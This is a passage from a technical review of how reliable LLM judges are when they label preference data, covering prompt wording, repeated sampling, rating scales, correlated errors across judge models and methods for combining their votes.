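Assuming that errors are independent across wordings is also optimistic. Suppose the annotator mislabels 5% of pairs under every wording, perhaps because it lacks a relevant fact, and each wording independently causes errors on 5% of the rest. A single wording is then wrong on 9.8% of pairs and a majority vote of three wordings on 5.7%, and adding more wordings can't bring the rate below 5%.

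### Wordings that ask different questions

These calculations assume that every wording measures the same quantity, but the three SP²DPO prompts don't quite do this because they stress different things. Suppose an annotator's ratings are always about 0.2 lower under the conservative prompt than under the relative one, and about 0.2 higher under the utility-focused one, with random errors of around 0.05. The median will then almost always be the rating from the relative prompt, so the label is as noisy as if the annotator had seen only that prompt. A mean would cut the noise variance to a third, and in this example the two offsets would cancel.

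Two annotators' confidence ratings for the earlier pair about the dog image fit this pattern. The stored judgements would show how often each prompt supplies the median across the dataset. If one prompt supplied it far more than a third of the time, the other two would be contributing little to the combined label.

If the order changes from pair to pair, the median reflects the answer to one question for some pairs and to another question for others, so the labels aren't strictly on one scale. A developer who wants to include several emphases could use a weighted mean instead, because the weights make explicit how much each emphasis counts.

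### How often equivalent wordings disagree

Several studies have tried to vary the wording of a prompt without changing the question. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 versions of the instructions for each of two labelling tasks, ten formal and ten conversational. Each version was adapted from a standard prompt and kept its labels and formatting. Liu ran every version on two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at a sampling temperature of 0.

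In one task, the models sorted 500 questions from the TREC dataset by the type of answer each question needed, such as a number, a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt's wording, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. Formal prompts gave slightly higher accuracy on average, but both styles included good and bad prompts.

Liu's main measure is the agreement between two wordings, regardless of whether either is right:

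agreement(i, j) = share of items that receive the same label under wordings i and j

GPT-4o mini gave a TREC question the same label under two different wordings of the prompt about 71% of the time, averaged over all pairs of wordings. A researcher who rephrased the instructions could therefore expect a different label for nearly three questions in ten.

Liu then took majority votes over groups of wordings and measured how well the votes of different groups agreed. For GPT-4o mini, average agreement rose from 0.71 with one wording to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. The spread between groups fell most sharply between one wording and three, and the gains levelled off after that. Accuracy also improved by about 9% with ten wordings, close to the accuracy of the best single wording, and the vote doesn't require knowing which wording is best.

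The figure for ten wordings probably overstates the benefit of voting. If the groups are random selections from the same 20 wordings, two groups of ten share five wordings on average, and the shared answers make their votes more similar. New wordings from other people would be a harder test. Liu also acknowledges that prompts written by one researcher may understate how much prompts vary in practice.

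The other task was to place 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Here Liu gave partial credit for near misses:

agreement(i, j) = average of 1 − |s_i − s_j| / D

where s_i and s_j are the scores under the two wordings and D is the largest possible distance between scores. By this measure the wordings hardly mattered. GPT-4o mini's closeness to the correct rating stayed between 0.755 and 0.770, and Llama's between 0.692 and 0.721. Liu concludes that factual knowledge anchors the answers and makes them resistant to rephrasing.

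The partial credit makes this result look stronger than it is. With six equally spaced ratings and 200 statements for each, a model that always chose "half true" would score 0.70, about the same as Llama. When Liu counted only exact matches, accuracy fell to around 30%, and pairs of wordings agreed on 46% to 71% of statements, which is no better than the agreement on TREC.

Another possible reason no PolitiFact wording stood out as especially good or bad is that the PolitiFact prompts defined every label, whereas the TREC prompts only listed names such as "Entity" and "Description". Clear definitions leave the rest of the wording less influence on the label.

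Liu calls stable but wrong answers "stubborn consistency" and warns that voting can reinforce them. The SP²DPO paper similarly concedes that combining prompts and annotators cannot guarantee a correct label.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested wording on a larger scale, with five judge models and 12 datasets. For each kind of judgement they used a published prompt and four rewrites by another language model, at a temperature close to 0. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

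Five runs of an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Across five wordings of the prompt, kappa averaged 0.40 over the eight kinds of judgement with listed results, and the reported overall figure was 0.24. Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered kappa for the unchanged prompt to 0.39, so rewording reduced consistency roughly as much as substantial random sampling did. Judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and least consistent when rating the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

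Some of the label changes may reflect differences in meaning between the prompts rather than instability. One of the original prompts asks whether a response is "understandable", and its rewrite asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. When human raters scored whether the paired prompts required the same task, the average was only 76 out of 100. Still, when ten people applied the same rewrites, their kappa was 0.80, so the differences in meaning affected people's labels much less than the models' labels.

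Errors from prompt wording don't always cancel out over a whole dataset. Subasic and colleagues ranked four systems by the correctness of their answers to factual questions, and 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, but on one set of dialogues the ranking never changed.

### Ratings are more fragile than choices

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from run-to-run noise. They gave 25 judges 880 items from datasets with human labels. Each judge saw each item four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. The effect of rewording is the agreement between labels given under the same wording minus the agreement between labels given under different wordings.

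| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Say whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two answers | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

The averages exclude judges that gave different answers to identical prompts more than 10% of the time. Models from the same company tend to behave alike. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the loss on either A-or-B task exceeded two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect.

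Much of the gap between rating and choosing comes from the number of possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the original disagreements were of a single point.

A strength label is a rating, so it is probably sensitive to the prompt's wording, whereas the choice of a pair's winner appears fairly robust to it. However, a one-point shift matters much less for a numerical label than the loss of exact agreement suggests. For example, moving magnitude from 0.6 to 0.7 at full confidence changes the SP²DPO temperature by only 0.027.

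### Repeating a prompt or rewording it

In the additive model used earlier, with V_w for the variance between wordings and V_e for the remaining noise, repeating a prompt and rewording it compare as follows:

variance from K runs of one wording = V_w + V_e/K

variance from one run of each of K wordings = V_w/K + V_e/K

For the same number of calls, the second is never larger. It is therefore better to use K calls on different wordings than to repeat one, as long as the wordings ask the same question and are about equally good. If one wording is clearly better than the rest, adding the others may be worse than repeating it.

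How much disagreement rewording the prompt adds depends on the model. On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating when the prompt was identical, but its ratings matched on only 66.8% of summaries when the wording changed, so repeating one prompt would be useless for this judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings matched on 67.0% of summaries with identical prompts and 61.6% with different ones. Most of its disagreement occurs without any change of wording, so repeated runs would help almost as much as new prompts.

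Both models ran at a temperature of 0, so this setting doesn't guarantee repeatable labels. Repeatability can also depend on how a model is called. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8% of its coherence ratings when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but only 68.4% when they sent it items in batches of fifty through an agent program that didn't let them set the temperature.

Other measurements of run-to-run inconsistency vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3, its most reliable judge on MT-Bench, gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. At a temperature of 0, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The order of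 the answers also varied between trials, so position bias may have caused some of the disagreement.

A single trial matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Average agreement reached 90% with three trials and 95% with 11. About half the pairs were easy and almost perfectly stable, while the hard ones reached only 90% even with 15 trials. A few initial runs can show which pairs need more, so repeating every call 11 times would be wasteful.

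Repeating a prompt only brings the result closer to the verdict its wording tends to produce. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second wording, with 20 trials for each, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Some of those majorities may have been close enough to change by chance, but many votes for one answer don't prove that another wording would give the same result.

### Vote, average or discard

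Subasic and colleagues compared ways of combining five prompt wordings on three datasets with human scores. UPHELD covers how closely a text matches a reference, Topical-Chat covers conversations, and LLM-Arena covers chatbot answers. The table shows correlations with the human scores.

| Method | UPHELD | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
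| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half the wordings | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, or the mean if there is no such score | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The mean beat the original wording on all three datasets, while the most common score did worse than the original on two. Voting is a poor way to combine graded scores because it ignores how far apart they are. If five wordings give 3, 3, 5, 6 and 7, the most common score is 3, although most of the scores are well above it, while the median is 5 and the mean is 4.8. Subasic and colleagues didn't test the median, which would probably have performed more like the mean than the vote.

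Accepting a score only when more than half the wordings produced it gave the highest correlations, and Subasic and colleagues recommend this method. But only 58.7% of items had such a score, and the rest were presumably harder to judge. The last row of the table is a fairer comparison with the mean because it covers every item. Its correlation is higher than the mean's on UPHELD and lower on the other two datasets. The advantage of consensus therefore seems to come largely from leaving out difficult items.

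Dropping the pairs on which the wordings disagree can be a good strategy for training data, for example when a developer has 60,000 pairs and can spare some. But the dropped pairs are not a random sample. They may include the subtle factual and safety errors for which a strength label would be most useful. Dropping them also does not remove any of the pairs on which every wording produces the same mistake.

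Subasic and colleagues didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come simply from judging more often. But at their near-zero temperature, repeated runs agreed so closely that repetition alone could not have contributed much. A useful comparison would have required a higher temperature.

They also trained a small classifier to predict when the original wording alone would match the consensus, so that only the other items would need extra calls. They calculate that this cuts the average from five calls to about two, but they apply the classifier's success rate on stable items (69.4%) to all items. On graded tasks, the original wording matched the consensus only 44% of the time. Correcting for this and for the unstable items the classifier misses, the average is about three calls, a reduction of roughly 40% rather than 60%.

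They report that combining prompts gave stronger reliability than combining models, and suggest that variety in prompts may matter more than variety in models. But if reliability means agreement, we should expect this result, because five wordings put to one model all share that model's offset. Comparing the labels with human ratings is a better test.

### Prompt detail, scale and model against human ratings

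In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten recent reasoning models, three prompts and four rating scales into 120 judge designs. Each design rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. The reference for each sentence was the average human rating, from ten people for sentiment and 15 for toxicity.

The prompts differed in detail as well as wording. The base prompt was a single instruction, the short one added guidance and three examples, and the long one explained every point on the scale and gave more examples and a reasoning procedure. The scales ran from 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and the team converted all scores to the 1 to 7 scale.

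The table reports two measures of error. Bias is a design's average signed error, so ratings that are too high cancel ratings that are too low. Per-item error ignores the sign, so errors in both directions add to it. The table shows the average change in each measure, in points on the 1–7 scale, when one choice varied and the others stayed fixed.

| Choice varied | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: per-item error | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: per-item error |
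|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variance. That holds for bias on sentiment, and especially for the direction of the bias. Swapping the model reversed the direction in 83% of comparisons on each task, while changing the prompt or the scale reversed it in 38% to 53%. On toxicity, however, the scale changed the bias more than the model did, and both the prompt and the scale affected per-item error more than the model did. Per-item error matters more to someone labelling individual pairs.

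Most of the effect of changing scales on toxicity ratings came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because 0 looks like a neutral answer. A harmless sentence should get −3, the equivalent of 1 on a 1-to-7 scale, but a judge that answers 0 to mean "not toxic" has in effect given it a 4. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average effect of changing scales fell from 0.19 points to 0.07. The longest prompt also reduced the overrating, presumably because it explained what each number meant.

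A scale should include zero only where zero has an obvious meaning. A scale from −3 to 3 makes more sense for preferences, where 0 means that neither answer is better and the sign shows which answer is preferred. It would be a bad choice for SP²DPO's magnitude, which has no negative values.

The scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 gave an average per-item error of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the two seven-point scales. Some of this gap comes from rounding, because the human averages are usually fractions. If these fractions are evenly spread, even a perfect judge restricted to whole numbers would be off by about 0.25 on average. Finer scales can therefore reduce numerical error, even though the results from Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest that more possible answers make exact agreement less likely.

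Prompt detail had little effect on sentiment, but on toxicity the longest prompt reduced the per-item error from 0.68 to 0.50. Unlike the scatter between equivalent wordings, this difference arose because one prompt was better, so averaging its ratings with those from the base prompt could easily make them worse. Improving the instructions should come before averaging ratings across versions of them.

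In a separate test, the ten models were given the right answers to 600 difficult questions and decided whether other answers were correct. They averaged 96.5% accuracy, and changing the model or prompt detail altered this by about a percentage point or less. However, accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the mistakes under the base prompt and 52.4% under the longest one. Two prompts can therefore be equally accurate but have different biases. Accuracy may be slightly overstated, because for most questions the reference verdict came from agreement among the same models.

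### What groups of three judges corrected

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also averaged the ratings from every group of three designs, under several rules about what could differ within a group. The table shows how much the average size of the bias fell compared with a single judge.

| What differed within the group | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with prompt and scale free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
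| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

If the biases of three judges were independent and centred on zero, averaging would reduce their typical size by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%. Groups whose judges could differ in everything came fairly close to that. Groups whose judges differed only in the model did not, because all three judges shared any bias from their common prompt and scale. On toxicity, that shared bias includes the overrating on the scale from −3 to 3.

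Varying only the scale reduced the bias on toxicity by 25.2%, but by just 4.6% without the scale from −3 to 3. The apparent benefit came from mixing one bad scale with better ones. Varying only the prompt also helped less than varying the model. Subasic and colleagues suggest the opposite, but this result is stronger evidence because it comes from a comparison with human ratings.

Adding a second judge brought the largest gain, and judges beyond the third added little.

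These percentages correspond to small amounts of bias. A single judge's average bias was 0.07 points on sentiment and 0.16 on toxicity, so a group of three removed about 0.03 and 0.06 points on a scale that spans six points. The percentages also describe bias over hundreds of sentences, where opposite errors cancel. The error on a typical sentence was much larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity, and the group results don't show how much averaging reduced it. That reduction may be smaller in percentage terms, since models tend to make mistakes on the same items.

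None of these experiments measured preference strength. They asked models to classify questions, rate single texts or choose between two answers, and a judgement of how much better one answer is could be more sensitive to wording than any of these. But the results do suggest a cheaper design for SP²DPO. It calls three annotators under three prompts each, which in the additive model gives the mean of the nine ratings a variance of

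V_a/3 + V_w/3 + V_e/9

where V_a is the variance between annotators. Giving each annotator a different prompt, and calling it only once, would result in

V_a/3 + V_w/3 + V_e/3

The two designs are equally good at reducing the offsets of annotators and wordings. The six extra calls per pair reduce only the remaining noise, which includes any unusual reaction of one annotator to one prompt. Whether that is worth 360,000 more calls depends on the size of V_e, which could be estimated from the stored ratings.

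## Nine judge models that were worth about two independent votes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's more varied groups of three judges had 35% to 37% less bias than a single judge. A new judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the others. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine well-known models differ in their mistakes.

### Why a majority should beat a single judge

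The classic argument for panels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each judge picks the better of two answers with probability p, and that the judges' mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, a majority vote is more accurate than one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Adding judges makes the vote less accurate if p is below one half.

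The formula for a majority vote over three wordings also applies to three judges. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, this rises to 90.1%. But if all the judges make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time however many there are.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped to popularise panels of language models. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). In one set of tests, the judges used a reference answer to decide whether a model had answered a question correctly, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and human annotators on three question sets.

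| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every set and cost seven to eight times less to run. A separate test used difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. The judges scored answers, and Verga and colleagues averaged the panel's scores. The chatbot ranking based on those averages had a correlation of 0.917 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.883 for the best single judge and 0.817 for GPT-4.

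However, the comparison with GPT-4 overstates the panel's advantage. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed almost three quarters of the panel's lead. The panel also beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and on HotpotQA Claude 3 Haiku alone did better than the panel.

### Counting independent votes

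Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets of everyday inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Every item has labels from 100 people, and the answer most of them chose counts as correct. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known.

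For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the error correlation φ:

φ = [P(both wrong) − e₁e₂] / √[e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' error rates. φ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. For example, if two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent and on 17.2% when φ is 0.391.

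The correlation determines how much a panel reduces random error. If k judges' errors all have variance σ² and each pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is

σ² · [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI the average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges would bring this number closer to 1/φ, or about 2.6, but could not raise it above that limit unless the new judges were less correlated with the rest.

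| Panel size | φ = 0.20 | φ = 0.391 (MNLI) | φ = 0.44 (RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.56 | 2.27 |

Three annotators, the number used in SP²DPO, would be worth about 1.7 independent votes at the MNLI correlation. Kohli measured every possible group of three judges on the panel and found an average of 1.69 votes and a maximum of 1.95. The other six judges together add only about half a vote.

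The same reasoning applies to SP²DPO's nine judgements per pair. Suppose that errors correlate at 0.391 between annotators, and at 0.8 between two prompts given to the same annotator. The second figure is only an assumption. Each judgement then has two close relatives and six more distant ones, and a plain average of all nine is worth

9 / (1 + 2 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.391) = 1.82

independent judgements. Calling each annotator only once would give 1.68, so under these assumptions the six extra calls add about 0.14.

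### What the nine judges achieved together

To measure how much independence would have helped, Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns but no tendency to fail together. The simulation drew each judge's vote independently, based on how often that judge had given each label for each correct label at each of three difficulty levels.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
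| Average error correlation φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote, % right | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge, % right | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges, % right | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The RewardBench column is the most relevant to preference labelling. On that benchmark, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote chose the better answer in 92.7% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone chose it in 95.5%.

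Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the number of effective votes. If two independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, so two judges are no more accurate than one. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 75.2% if each vote were either right or wrong. The panel reached 72.0%, which is between those two figures and about what we would expect from a panel worth two to three votes.

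The judges' errors may be correlated because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. Some items could still be hard for language models in particular, but a developer would face the same problem either way.

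A more serious objection to the human reference is that it counts a model as wrong for siding with a large minority of people, so nine models that do so together look like nine correlated failures. On the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35.3% of people had given the panel's answer, and 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. Some of these "errors" are therefore reasonable readings. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has fixed answers, has the lowest figure of all.

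Human panels were less redundant. Kohli estimated from the human labels that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison favours people somewhat, since their own majority defines the right answer.

### Unanimous verdicts and judges from different companies

A developer who sends disputed items to an expert and accepts the unanimous ones may accept wrong labels. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Unanimity is still informative, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items, but it is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be. Correlated errors also make it unsurprising when all the annotators endorse a bad label, as they did in SP²DPO's published reasoning pair.

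Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent this. On MNLI, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.389. The three most similar pairs all crossed company lines:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603)
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588)
- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564)

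Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest correlation, at 0.161, so some combinations are much better than others, but the company behind each model is a poor guide to which ones. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93, because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The company mattered more on RewardBench, where the correlation between judges from the same family averaged 0.109 higher than for other pairs.

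A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same overlap in models answering questions instead of judging. It analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. So although better judges make fewer mistakes, a second judge may catch a smaller share of them.

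Even when mixing companies lowers the correlation, the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rearranging the formula for φ shows why:

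P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ · √[e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)]

The first term depends only on how often each model errs, so adding a less accurate model to lower φ raises that term. That increase can cancel the gain from the lower φ.

### Rewording and repeated sampling

Kohli also reran the MNLI test with different prompts and a higher sampling temperature. The number of effective votes barely changed from the original 2.18. It was 2.17 with a reworded prompt, 2.15 with the label order reversed and 2.17 with the temperature raised to 0.5. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

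In each of these tests, every judge received the same new prompt. The tests therefore show that one unlucky wording didn't cause the overlap, but not whether giving each judge a different prompt would reduce it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results suggest that it might, since their groups corrected more bias when the prompt and scale could vary along with the model.

Asking one model repeatedly is usually worse than asking several models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built panels from repeated samples of a single judge at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the error correlation between samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. Five samples are worth 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and 1.34 at 0.68. Five different models with Kohli's average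 correlation would be worth 1.95.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether correlation explains these panels' disappointing accuracy. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another dataset, PandaLM. When they included the measured correlation, the typical errors fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Panels of different models also did worse than they would if their votes were independent.

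### Can better weights rescue the panel?

An ordinary vote counts the weakest judge as much as the strongest, so weighting the judges might help. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, does this without human labels. It usually starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct, then estimates how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is true. It uses those estimates to recalculate which labels are probably true, and repeats the two steps until the results settle.

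Kohli compared it with two methods that learn their weights from human labels. One gives more weight to accurate judges. The other also accounts for error correlations, so judges that largely duplicate the others count for less. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
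| Weights from accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |

Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy changed almost nothing. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights would have been similar and could have reversed only close votes. Dawid–Skene gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true label, so if several judges share a mistake, their agreement can inflate its estimates of their reliability.

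The correlation-based weights did best on three of the four datasets and closed 20.6% of the gap to independent judges on RewardBench, but they did 2.5 points worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers them too unstable to rely on and argues that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion from about two votes' worth of information.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the effective number describes a plain average, and a method that identifies the pattern behind a shared error can sometimes subtract it. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each score as a mixture of the answer's quality and other factors that influence several judges at once, such as length. The team tested this with 11 to 20 small judges of up to 14 billion parameters. For preference pairs, the judges gave a strength from −3 to 3, but the team checked only whether the combined score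 favoured the right answer. On one set of summaries, it did so for 81.4% of pairs, compared with 68.3% for a plain average and 70.5% for Dawid–Skene.

CARE's gains elsewhere were uneven. On a dataset of Reddit answers, one of its two versions reached 69.5% and the other 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for the plain average. The headline 26.8% error reduction on UltraFeedback scores is relative to a majority vote, which is poorly suited to graded scores. Relative to the plain average, the reduction is about 9%.

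CARE has to identify which of the common factors is quality. For graded scores, it uses the strongest one by default. If all the judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, this default will be wrong, and you can't detect the error from the scores alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) suits graded ratings from judges of very different reliability. It estimates from the ratings alone how closely each judge follows differences in item quality, and gives little weight to a judge who rates almost at random. Dawid–Skene treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so for a seven-point scale it has to estimate 42 probabilities per judge. AGORA uses the order of the points and needs only seven parameters, so it can work with far fewer items. On three benchmarks, its combined ratings matched human ratings better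 than the mean and the other score-combining methods did. But it also treats the judges' ratings as independent for a given level of item quality, so an error they all share becomes part of the estimated quality.

### The same limit for averaged scores

Strength labels are usually averages of ratings, to which the same mathematics applies. In *Decision System Engineering* (2026), Arbuzov divides each evaluator's error into fresh noise, a bias that evaluators share to some degree and a bias that is common to all of them. If the errors that vary between evaluators have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

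σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and the variance falls toward ρσ². Averaging doesn't change the common bias, so the formula leaves it out.

The following example uses invented numbers. Each annotator's rating of the gap between two answers has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, and these errors have a correlation of 0.4 between annotators. Every annotator also overrates the gap by 0.10. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which combines random error and bias.

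| Annotators | Random error of the average | Common bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.10 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.116 | 0.10 | 0.153 |
| 9 | 0.102 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| Unlimited | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.138 |

Three annotators provide nearly two thirds of the possible improvement. After that, more than half of the remaining squared error would persist even if more annotators of the same kind were added.

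Agreement can give a false sense of precision. Arbuzov gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging them removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it reduces the noise that varies between runs to 0.29 of one evaluator's. Repeating the evaluation would therefore give nearly the same answer, with nearly as much bias as a single evaluator's.

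Annotators can have a high effective number of votes and still share a bias. Correlation measures whether their errors rise and fall together around their averages, so nine annotators could have nine effective votes even if they all overrated every gap by 0.10. A shared bias that varies from pair to pair, such as a preference for longer answers, does raise the correlation.

### A panel or the best single judge?

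The results from Verga and colleagues and from Kohli mostly concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kohli's panel beat its average member on MNLI, by 72.0% to 67.5%, but it had no meaningful advantage over its best member there and was clearly worse than its best member on the other three datasets. Verga and colleagues' earlier panel narrowly beat its best member on two of three question sets.

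Weaker judges in a panel can outvote a strong one when they share a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so voting often failed to select the correct answer.

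If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average score of three typical judges has 60% of the error variance of one judge's score. A single judge with a lower error variance than that is the better choice, assuming it has the same bias as the average. If the errors were independent, the single judge's error variance would have to be below 33% of a typical judge's.

The best judge varies by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on RewardBench and SNLI, but it came third on MNLI, with 68.3% accuracy. A developer who chose it based on the RewardBench results and used it on MNLI would have done worse than the panel. Identifying the best judge for a task therefore requires human labels from that task.

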